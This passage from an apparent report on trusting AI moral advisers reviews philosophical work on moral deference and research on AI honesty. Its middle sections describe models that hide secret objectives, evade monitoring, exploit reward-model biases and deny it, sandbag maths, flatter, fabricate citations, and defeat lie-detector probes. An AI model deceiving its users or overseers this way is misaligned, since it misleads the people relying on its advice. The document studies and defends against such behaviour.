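Their own explanation first sets aside the cases where deference is plainly fine. John may rely on a friend who knows which charity saves the most lives per dollar, because that is a question of fact. He may also ask a colleague to suggest a grade for a disruptive student's essay, because his annoyance could bias him. In the remaining cases, the two people know the same relevant facts and are equally clear-headed and unbiased. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers, and it is unreasonable to rely wholly on a peer's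 opinion about anything. If the minister were 20% confident in a claim and a peer were 80% confident, then on the most conciliatory common view she should move to about 50%, which is still well short of adopting the peer's belief.

But the minister's adviser may not be her peer. It has read far more than she has, and it may reason better. Davia and Palmira don't deny that there are moral experts. They claim only that there are none in the cases philosophers use to make moral deference look suspicious. So a track record is still important under their explanation, because it could show that the adviser knows more than the minister or is less biased, and that she may therefore reasonably move more than halfway towards its view. But it would show this only for checkable subjects.

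Their explanation also has the doubtful implication that deference should stop seeming odd once the adviser is clearly superior. Many people would still be uneasy if the minister took the figure of 0.5 from a system far cleverer than any human and could give no reason for the figure. Hills's explanation accounts for that unease better.

### The risk to other people

The philosopher David Enoch defends moral deference in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). As he summarises the argument in *Moral Deference*, people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least other things being equal. If someone else is more likely to be right, deferring can be admirable and even morally required. The minister's understanding is good for her, but farmers, poor families and hens will suffer if she insists on reaching her own conclusion and gets it wrong.

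How much deference this supports depends on how reliable each party is. Suppose she gets 60% of yes-or-no moral questions about farming right, while an adviser would get 90% right if its moral beliefs were sound and 50% if they were unsound. Deferring then improves her odds only if she is more than 25% sure that her adviser's beliefs are sound. At 30%, she should expect it to be right 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62% of the time, so deferring would slightly reduce her risk of acting wrongly. At 20%, the figure is 58%, so she should rely on herself.

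On Enoch's view, a record could settle whether she should defer only if it measured moral reliability. The ministry's file doesn't contain such a record, and moral experts are hard to identify without one. Her own 60% is also a guess, and Enoch's argument never requires someone who overrates their own moral judgement to defer.

The case for deferring to a more reliable adviser may also be weaker when the adviser is an AI that many governments use. If 101 ministers each had a 60% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time. If they all deferred to the same adviser, who was right 62% of the time, they would all be wrong together the other 38%. Real ministers share many prejudices, so 98% is far too high. Still, an argument for one person deferring doesn't by itself justify everyone deferring to the same source.

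Enoch agrees that moral deference seems "fishy". He explains this by saying that moral judgements are tied to emotions, which respond to the particular things that make an act good or bad. A decent person is moved by the hen's pain rather than by the bare thought that hurting it is wrong, and someone who defers may have only that thought. He also thinks the unease extends to any evidence that an act is wrong if it doesn't show why. For example, if a warning light came on whenever a policy was unjust, relying on it would feel strange even though nobody had given advice.

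The two sides are closer on what to do than they first appear. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that deference can be second best and still nearly always the right choice. If someone can learn a moral fact by deferring, and could otherwise learn it only with great difficulty, refusing to defer might well lead them to do something wrong. Reaching the same knowledge alone would be better, but missing out on that is often a small loss compared with acting wrongly. This seems the most sensible position for a minister who has to decide this week. She could act on the adviser's view now and keep working on the question herself. This position depends, though, on the adviser knowing the moral fact.

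### Three experiments on AI moral advice

Hills and Enoch both describe how people should use advice, while Landes and colleagues tested how people in Britain do use it. Their scenarios were everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the seller should do on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

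In Study 1, 189 people considered six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written in favour of one option. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed source made no significant difference to their answers, although they rated the human as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for the AI). Nobody answered before reading the advice, so the study can't show how far each kind of advice moved them.

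Study 2 measured the change directly, and it comes closest to testing the effect of a track record. Each of 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a system called AdviceAI, read its advice on the dilemma and answered again. During the trial, AdviceAI gave three pieces of advice, two of them in reply to questions the participant had made up. The researchers had instructed it to be useful to some people and useless to others. For example, the useless version advised one person who asked about lazy teammates that the group should hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the useless version's at −33, a gap of 3.4 standard deviations.

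Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma, and it was about equally persuasive. The published coefficients imply that selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option whether AdviceAI had been useful or useless. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points the other way after a useful trial and 11 after a useless one. The gap between the two kinds of advice was therefore about 24 points after a useful trial and 29 after a useless one. This 5-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30), but given its standard error, a useful trial is unlikely to have widened the gap by more than about 5 points.

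The same people said they would be much more willing to follow AdviceAI's advice if it had performed well. Earlier performance explained 23% of the variation in these answers that the study's other factors did not (partial eta-squared). Performance affected how much trust people reported, but not how far they changed their moral judgements.

Study 2 bears on the minister's question only indirectly, because it varied how useful the earlier advice was, not whether the AI had been honest or accurate about facts. A factual record might matter even less than the usefulness of earlier advice, since it is further removed from the moral question. But people may forgive useless advice more readily than lies. By the end of the study, after one sensible piece of advice, the quality rating of the useless version had risen from −33 to about 1, and it might have recovered more slowly if participants had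 caught AdviceAI lying. Three replies are also a much shorter record than three years of checked answers.

In Study 3, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons given for the advice instead. AdviceAI performed well in the trial and then recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants. Some read the usual advice with plausible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Others read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

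The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, and the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it (partial eta-squared for the contrast = 0.09). Plausible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept an AI's recommendation if it seems good enough and has no obvious warning signs, without being persuaded by the reasons.

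That reading is plausible, but a little stronger than the data support. The average shift across the plausible-reasons and no-reasons groups was 8.4 points, which puts the plausible-reasons group at about 10. A real advantage of 3 points could have gone undetected. Most people could also have thought of the reasons themselves for taking the extra money, so reading them may have added little. In support of the reading, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently found that a short justification didn't make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive in a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. The extra-money study's finding that absurd reasons backfired needs to be replicated, because its researchers had not predicted it.

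If Landes and colleagues are right, people's behaviour is likely to satisfy neither Hills, who wants people to be moved by reasons, nor Enoch, who wants them to defer to whoever is more reliable. Neither plausible reasons nor a glaring difference in past performance had much effect.

### Stated distrust and the effect of agreement

In surveys, people seem resistant to moral advice from an AI. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in all. In the first two, with 1,008 and 1,030 people, participants judged dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. They then read a recommendation from either a human or an AI adviser. Given the same advice, they trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame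 someone more for following it. The effects on trust were modest, with standardised coefficients of 0.12 and 0.29.

Participants' agreement with the advice predicted their trust better than whether the adviser was human. When Myers and Everett included both in the same models, the coefficients for agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.63, and those for a human adviser from 0.14 to 0.32. However, people who agreed with an AI's advice were more inclined to treat the agreement as a fluke, while those who agreed with a human's advice expected to agree with that person again.

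Participants also tended to trust advisers less when they gave utilitarian advice, such as killing one person to save several, and they expected AIs to give such advice. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on whether people are comfortable with an AI's moral reasoning and not just on its accuracy. His first two studies with Myers support the point about moral reasoning, but they gave participants no record of the advisers' accuracy, so they can't show how much one would have increased trust.

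The two papers, both of which Everett worked on, have compatible results because they measured different things. Myers and Everett asked people how much they trusted an adviser, and recorded their moral judgements only before the advice. Landes and colleagues measured whether advice affected the judgements themselves. In their Study 1, the same people rated the AI as less reliable than the philosopher but gave its advice as much weight. An AI's moral advice may therefore influence the minister's colleagues even if they say they distrust it.

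### When agreement distorts a factual record

Agreement may also affect how people judge a source's factual record. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) had Americans learn about four "sources", which they believed were other participants but which were really algorithms. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of political statements, and two on 20%. Within each pair, one source was right 80% of the time at an unrelated task, deciding whether coloured shapes were "blaps", and the other was right half the time, no better than guessing. Participants saw each source classify 20 shapes and learned after each one whether the source was right. They then chose whose answers to see on new shapes, believing that better performance could earn them a bigger bonus.

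In Experiment 1, 97 people chose the accurate political ally 33% of the time, the guessing ally 30%, the accurate opponent 24% and the guessing opponent 13%. With no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time. They preferred an ally who was guessing to an opponent who was usually right. In Experiment 2, with 101 new people, the order was the same (33%, 27%, 23% and 18%), but the preference for the guessing ally over the accurate opponent was no longer statistically significant.

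Participants also misjudged the sources' skill. In both experiments, they rated the guessing ally as more competent with shapes than the accurate opponent (69 against 63 out of 100 in Experiment 1, and 67 against 62 in Experiment 2). The evidence they had seen clearly favored the opponent. A source is about 47 times as likely to get 16 out of 20 right if its true accuracy is 80% as it is if it is guessing.

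People still consulted accurate sources more often overall. In Experiment 1, they changed their answer 58% of the time when the accurate political opponent disagreed with them, compared with 42% for the political opponent who guessed. The experiments may exaggerate the effect of politics, because Marks and colleagues kept only participants who had correctly learned which sources were politically similar to them. These people may have been paying unusual attention to politics.

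Marks and colleagues studied how political agreement affects judgements of factual skill, whereas the minister hopes to use her adviser's factual record to judge its moral advice. But if she agrees with what it says about animals, she may remember its factual record as better than it was, and then take that record as a reason to trust the moral advice she already agreed with. A written file of scored answers protects her from this only if she consults it and the staff who score the answers don't know what the adviser has said about animals.

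People's trust in an adviser seems to depend only loosely on its record. They notice when an adviser has performed well and say they trust it more, but their trust also depends strongly on whether it agrees with them, and an AI's earlier performance had little effect on how much its advice changed their moral judgements. None of these studies showed people an AI's record of factual honesty and then measured how much the AI influenced them on a moral question. Researchers could do this by adapting Study 2. Participants would check 20 factual answers from AdviceAI, which would include several lies for some participants and none for others. Everyone would then read the same advice about the uncle's laptop.

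## Whether honesty in language models is general or varies by subject

In the earlier example with three kinds of adviser, the minister could never be more than 75% sure that hers was honest about pigs, however many of its factual answers her staff checked. To get past that limit, she needs a better estimate of how often models are honest on some subjects and deceptive on others. Records from working advisers can't provide that estimate, because nobody can score their moral answers. But researchers can train a model to be honest or dishonest on one subject and then test it on another where they know the answers.

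Training a model to admit its mistakes in chemistry should also make it more open about other things if honesty is a general trait, but should improve little besides its answers about chemistry if honesty is a set of separate habits.

### Training honesty on one subject

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to admit to wrong answers on school questions. They used 385 questions from 12 subjects, pairing each once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply truthfully with yes or no. None of the 770 examples involved a secret aim.

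The researchers then gave the model longer jobs, each with a hidden objective that it was instructed to keep strictly confidential. In one job, it had to arrange travel for conference visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, although these cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

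Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden aim. Afterward, it nearly always did, and it confessed falsely at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden aims that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the job, while the original model had revealed none. Training on short quiz exchanges changed how the model behaved after jobs of 20 to 150 turns, which is good evidence that honesty is at least partly general.

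The training changed what the model admitted, but the model still pursued the hidden aims about as often as before and evaded monitoring just as well. An adviser with this training might still slant a briefing about animals and admit it only if the minister asked. The wording of her question would matter too. The model revealed more when the researchers began with a multiple-choice question, and it denied or refused more often when they asked directly what its secret objective was. Questions about harm worked least well, partly because booking an expensive flight isn't obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful. If so, a model may be more candid about having a secret instruction than about whether it did anything wrong.

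A further experiment suggests that the training spread honesty rather than accuracy. The team picked expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, so that its belief differed from the truth. Most of the effect on hidden aims disappeared when they trained it to judge answers by the answer key, but much of the effect came back when they trained it to judge answers by its own mistaken belief. If moral training works the same way, developers who reward a model for giving the moral answers they think correct, regardless of what it believes, may do little to improve its honesty.

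The result may not hold for aims that a model acquires in training. Li and colleagues wrote the hidden aim into the model's instructions, where the model could easily read it, but a model that picked up an aim gradually might not be able to describe it. The study's training also made GPT-4.1 less obedient. On a separate test, it followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its confessions may therefore come from disobeying an order to keep quiet, although Li and colleagues doubt this is the main cause.

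Wang and colleagues did include lies that models had learned in training. They took five settings in which Claude models often lied, and tried to make the models more honest by training them on examples from outside those settings. In one example, a model acting as a car adviser is told to play down safety faults, and admits this when a customer asks. This training raised average honesty across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Extra training on code or ordinary web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement wasn't just due to the models forgetting how to lie.

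Honesty varied widely around the average. The best combination of training and prompting raised it to around 80% or more in three settings, including one where a model had learned to follow coded instructions and deny knowing about them. But some of the training examples resembled one of the other two settings, so not all of this success shows that honesty generalizes widely. A model with a hidden objective was honest about its goals only 36% of the time after honesty training. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well that model understands its own objective, so some of its false answers may come from ignorance.

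The researchers also tried, with little success, to confine honesty to a special mode that a user could switch on. The models still lied sometimes in the honest mode, and training them in that mode also made their ordinary replies more honest. Even training a model to lie in its ordinary replies at the same time did not clearly separate the two. This difficulty is evidence that honesty is a general trait.

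### Training deception on one subject

Researchers have had more success at confining deception. A team that included Samuel Marks built the model with the hidden objective, and Wang and colleagues describe how it worked. The team trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about 52 invented biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. It put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong and made up other reasons when users asked why. If someone asked about hidden objectives, it replied that it strove for complete honesty.

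Even here, the effects of training extended beyond its examples. In tests unlike its training, the model showed a general drive to get high scores from reward models. This gives some support to the earlier worry that an adviser trained to please its raters would flatter the minister about animals.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 selectively deceptive models at the UK's AI Security Institute from two versions of the open model Qwen. One type invents academic citations, but only on questions about AI safety. Another does badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language. A third flatters users who appear to work at Anthropic and gives everyone else balanced feedback. The type closest to the minister's worry dodges or reframes requests that could increase animal suffering, such as requests for meat recipes, and denies doing so when asked. The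 team also trained these models to answer trivia questions normally, so checking a file of their factual answers would probably not have revealed the deception.

At least some of these models seem to hold the belief they deny. A model trained to think its user was female used feminine forms when it translated her words into French, then told her it had no information about her gender. On questions unlike those in its training, this kind of model acted on its hidden belief 60% of the time when based on the older version of Qwen and 78% when based on the newer one.

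A model can answer factual questions normally and still deceive people about one moral subject, but producing such a model took deliberate work. Cooney and colleagues used about 2,000 questions for each type, including borderline cases that taught the model when to deceive and when not to. Even so, one of the 14 models they tried to make didn't lie consistently enough to use. This suggests sharply selective deception is less likely to arise by accident than a looser habit such as flattery.

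Teaching a model to give false answers can also leave it truthful elsewhere. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on quiz examples, half of which had wrong answers, yet it did about as well as before on three difficult tests of knowledge and mathematics, at least when it reasoned step by step. Dishonesty did spread to a closely related task. When they taught the model the wrong answers without also teaching it to admit they were wrong, its accuracy at judging whether its earlier answers were true fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues also cite experiments by Jan Betley and others in which models trained to write insecure code could say that their code was insecure, so a model can evidently behave badly in one area and still be honest about it.

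Political censorship is an ordinary reason a developer might make a model open about some subjects and not others. According to Li and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 learned in training not to discuss certain politically sensitive topics, but researchers got it to discuss them by writing the first words of its reply. Declining to discuss a topic isn't lying, but someone who had checked only the model's mathematics would have had no warning that it avoided these topics.

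### Whether lie detectors could close the gap

If the minister could detect a lie about pigs directly, she wouldn't need to know whether honesty is general. A lie detector for AI looks for signs that a model disbelieves what it says, so in principle it can work even when people don't agree on the right moral answer.

The simplest way to detect a model's lies is to show it its own statements and ask whether they are false. Wang and colleagues found that this worked fairly well, even for models they had trained to lie. The average AUROC was 0.82, meaning a randomly chosen lie got a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement 82% of the time. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 0.88. A model that had learned to lie in one setting often marked the lie as false in another. The minister could therefore give her adviser's briefing to a fresh copy of the same model and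 ask whether it contained falsehoods. A model trained to defend its lies in every setting might escape detection, and Wang and colleagues made little effort to build one.

Cooney and colleagues tested harder cases with four detectors. Two were probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The Apollo probe learned from true and false statements. The Did-You-Lie probe read the activations as the model answered whether it had just lied. The third detector asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in how strongly the model leaned towards yes or no. The fourth was a separate model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the tested model's written reasoning and judged whether that model was lying.

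The first three worked well when the model was prompted to lie but much less well when it was trained to. The table gives their median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies they caught and the share of honest statements they labeled honest. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
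| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on lies that came from training. But to verify the models' hidden beliefs, the team had kept only replies whose written reasoning showed clear signs of them. This gave the judge an advantage it might not have with a real deceiver.

Encouragingly, across 31 open models of very different sizes, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. However, those tests covered only lies the models were instructed to tell. Figures in this field are also easy to get wrong. An earlier study of the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest replies. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the study and corrected a problem in how the released code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

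Suppose the minister starts at her ceiling of 75% and runs a detector on the adviser's statement about pigs. If the detector is right 65% of the time about both lies and honest statements, and it finds nothing wrong, she should be about 85% sure that the adviser is honest:

(0.75 × 0.65) / (0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35) ≈ 0.85.

A detector that is right half the time would leave her confidence at 75%. She would need one that is right about 86% of the time to reach 95% after a single clean result. Running the same detector on more statements would help less than it seems, because it might miss every lie for the same reason.

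The calculation also assumes that the detector works as well on moral statements as on the ones used to test it. Confirming that would take a set of known moral lies. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes something else, which is itself a kind of lie detection, so they can test a detector only on lies they can already expose in some other way. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that others had trained to deceive and, for most of them, found little evidence that the models believed something other than what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just repeat the phrase without any sense that it is false.

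They distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that detectors will support very confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for now. A minister who wanted to use a detector to confirm that her adviser was sincere about pigs would be relying on the strong hope.

### Whether dishonesty looks the same on every subject

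A dishonesty detector trained on chemistry could work on ethics if dishonesty produced the same pattern inside a model whatever the subject. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) looked for such a pattern in five small models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters). She trained one version of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. She then trained a probe to tell the two versions apart by their activations.

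The probe was almost perfect on the original questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every model. It also worked on questions from seven school and university subjects, including philosophy, biology, physics and world history, scoring above 0.99 for four of the models and 0.91 for the smallest. This seems to be strong evidence for a general mark, though the score pools all seven subjects, so the probe could have done better or worse on philosophy alone. The philosophy questions also came from a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, unlike a question about the moral weight of a pig's pain.

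Zolfaghari's own checks weaken the result further. When she trained two versions of a model on randomly chosen data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell those apart almost perfectly too. The two kinds of difference did not overlap much inside the models, but a probe may still be partly detecting which training a model had. When she reworded the original questions, the honesty probe's score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than guessing, so it had probably not found dishonesty itself.

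Zolfaghari calls the models' behavior "synthetic dishonesty" but does not claim that a model knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one. Some of the models may have been sincere but mistaken, and so still honest in the sense the minister needs.

### How models advise when honesty has a price

The experiments so far mostly concern facts and secret aims. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, asked models about everyday moral conflicts in which honesty costs money. In one, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced, and telling the truth means losing a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000. They tested six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, plus Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

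When the open models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often the more they stood to lose by being honest. Reasoning first made them more likely to choose the honest option, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. By contrast, people tend to become less honest when they have time to think, according to earlier research that Yuan and colleagues cite.

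The models were recommending honesty to someone else, and a person can advise a colleague to admit a mistake and still lie about her own work. The study shows that models usually favour honesty as a value, even when it somewhat disadvantages the user, but it doesn't measure whether the models themselves say what they believe.

For each model, Yuan and colleagues listed the dilemmas in which reasoning changed its recommendation from deception to honesty. When they compared two models' lists, on average only 17% of the dilemmas on either list were on both. If the topic decided where a model was weak, most models should have had trouble with the same dilemmas. The differences seem to come more from quirks of each model, so the minister can't safely assume that one adviser's test results apply to another.

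The written reasoning was also a poor predictor of recommendations to deceive. Gemini 3 Flash read the reasoning of one of the Gemma models, with any statement of the decision cut off, and tried to predict the model's recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when the model went on to recommend honesty, but only about 53% of the time when the model recommended deception. Many of the texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons. This gives further reason to doubt that reading an adviser's reasoning would expose a lie about pigs as reliably as it exposed lies by Cooney and colleagues' trained deceivers.

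Deceptive recommendations changed more often than honest ones when the researchers reworded the dilemma, asked again or added random noise to the model's activations. The researchers think honest answers occupy a larger and more stable region inside the model. A general leaning towards honesty would produce part of this pattern anyway. If a model drew each answer at random and chose honesty 80% of the time, a second draw would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones.

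Even so, the minister has another reason to compare her adviser's answers across different wordings of a question. If its answer about pigs kept changing, that would be a warning. A stable answer would be weaker evidence in its favor, because training can make a false statement stable too.

### Training on checkable questions about the model itself

The study design closest to what the minister needs comes from research on whether AI systems have feelings. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) examines whether a model could ever give useful evidence about whether it is in pain. A model's answer means little at present, because models learn to imitate what people write about themselves and to give the replies that human raters reward.

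Perez and Long propose first training a model to give true answers in general. Developers would then train it on questions about itself that they can check, such as how accurately it answers questions on a topic, whether it wrote a given passage, or how it would reply to a given prompt. They would hold back whole categories of these questions, such as which part of the input most influenced an answer, and test the model on them. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust its answers to questions nobody can check, such as whether it has desires.

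To see whether those answers came from introspection or from text the model had read, researchers would train a second version on similar questions that weren't about itself. Suppose that, when asked whether it has desires, the first version answers yes 60% of the time and the second 40%. The odds of a yes are then 1.5 and about 0.67, so introspection has multiplied the odds by 2.25. If both versions answered yes equally often, the self-knowledge training would have added nothing. The researchers would also ask leading questions in both directions, to see whether the model just agreed with whoever was asking.

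The design fits moral advice better than it might seem, because an adviser's belief about how much a pig's pain matters is a fact about the adviser rather than about pigs or morality. As with the question about desires, only the adviser may be able to report the answer. Training of this kind might therefore justify trusting an adviser to report its moral beliefs sincerely, whether or not those beliefs are sound.

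Perez and Long were not confident that their plan would work, and the results since have been mixed. They later joined the team behind *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024), which tested part of the plan. The team trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as whether they would answer a prompt with an odd or an even number. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on 30,000 examples.

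A model might learn to predict its own replies just by studying its past behaviour, as an outsider could. To check, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict the replies of Llama 70B, a model from Meta, using as many examples as Llama had received about itself. Llama still predicted its own replies better, by 17 percentage points, which suggests that it had access to information the examples didn't contain. But they had less success with complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write. The training also failed to help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of the same model. The successful tests used new prompts with familiar kinds of question, a much smaller step than moving from arithmetic to desires.

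A more promising experiment concerns the weight a model gives to different considerations, the same thing the minister's low-weight and high-weight advisers disagreed about. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) recounts that researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights, then asked them how much each feature had counted. The models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. After the models were trained on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 on subjects held back from the training. The models also got better at reporting weights that nobody had trained into them, in areas the training didn't cover, where the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

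This is the best evidence so far that honesty about checkable matters can carry over to a model's own values. But with a correlation of 0.7, the reports account for only about half of the variation in the true weights. The reports may also have come from facts the models had learned about themselves, rather than from access to how they were making the decision. That distinction matters less to the minister than whether the reports stay accurate when she asks about something new.

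*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), by contrast, says in its subtitle that what language models say about themselves is generic. If their statements about their moral views are generic too, an adviser could sound thoughtful and balanced however much weight it actually gave to animals.

Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a model's self-reports against what is happening inside it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted representations into models' activations and tested how this affected what the models reported about their internal states. Because the researchers knew what they had inserted, they could check the reports against it. The models were sometimes accurate, and the most capable ones in the test, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best.

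*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares how a model makes a decision with how it describes the preference behind that decision. The researchers trained models to decide on behalf of fictional characters, and some began to report the preferences they had learned without being trained to report them. In the models whose reports were accurate, the two processes relied on more similar parts of the network. This similarity might help with assessing moral advice, because researchers can look for it without knowing whether a report is true or even understanding it. So far, the evidence comes from a restricted setting with simple preferences.

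*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) carried out the last step of Perez and Long's design, asking models uncheckable questions, but without first training them to describe themselves accurately. The researchers asked whether the models had subjective experiences, using about 50 basic questions and many more about particular senses and emotions. They also trained classifiers on the models' activations to check whether each model internally treated its own answer as true. They found no reliable evidence of self-reported sentience. A ministry could use the same procedure to ask an adviser about pigs, but it would have to trust a classifier much like the Apollo probe, which did little better than guessing on lies that models had learned in training.

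## How far moral advice can be tested without known answers

Even a perfect lie detector would show the minister only what her adviser believes about pigs, not whether that belief is right. She has no known answer to compare it with, but she can still detect some faults. If an adviser contradicts itself, gets its facts wrong or changes its mind when someone reorders the options, something has gone wrong whatever the right answer is. A partial check is a test that can expose such faults without supplying the right answer.

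Passing such a test is usually weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose the minister thinks her adviser has a 10% chance of having sound moral beliefs, and suppose 90% of sound advisers and 60% of unsound ones would pass. A pass should raise her confidence to about 14%, while a failure should lower it to under 3%. A pass is stronger evidence when few unsound advisers would pass, and how many would pass varies a lot between tests.

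### The same dilemma in different words

The simplest check is to ask the same question in several ways. The minister could ask whether the state should ban cages for laying hens and then, in a new conversation, whether it should keep allowing them. An adviser that answers "no" both times has contradicted itself.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder looked for such biases. They first gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

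Both biases reappeared when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent forms, and when they used everyday conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. The human participants' answers stayed fairly stable and showed no general leaning towards "no".

The leaning towards "no" is a fault, because it can lead a model to say that the state should neither ban cages nor allow them, which no moral view implies. A preference for inaction is harder to condemn. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and a model could hold that view consistently. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that deciding which biases a model should have is itself an ethical choice. The minister should still want to know about the preference, because cages are already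 legal, so a model that favours inaction will tend to oppose a ban for reasons largely unrelated to the hens.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgements don't hold up.

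### Ranking one wrong against another

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested newer models than those studies did, including GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, for a different kind of inconsistency. If an adviser thinks that breaking a hen's bones is worse than cheating a farmer, and that cheating a farmer is worse than damaging a shrine, it should not think that damaging a shrine is worse than breaking a hen's bones. Comparisons without such loops are transitive. If there is a loop, the wrongs can't be ranked from worst to least bad, so the adviser can't have made its choices by weighing them on a single scale.

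The researchers used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty and violations of sanctity. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of comparisons. They read off the probability the model gave each option at the start of its reply, rather than asking each question many times.

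In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss settled each pair, only about one set in 400 would fit a single ranking (7!/2²¹ ≈ 0.24%). But only eight sets showed strong preferences throughout, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability in every pair. Six of those sets came from GPT-5.2.

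Wasson and colleagues compared two orders of presenting the options for each model at each level of severity, and the ranking or the pattern of loops changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, then as the second least bad after the researchers swapped the options. A model that always chose the first option could produce a perfectly consistent ranking if the testers took their pairs from one fixed list, and the exact reverse if they swapped each pair. The minister would therefore learn little from a consistent ranking in a single presentation order.

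Averaging an adviser's answers can hide their inconsistency. Suppose an adviser gives a 90% probability that caging hens is worse than raising the price of eggs when the question mentions hens first, and 20% when it mentions eggs first. The average, 55%, looks like a mild opinion, although both answers were strong. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people in an earlier study had judged. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the model's rankings from individual sets.

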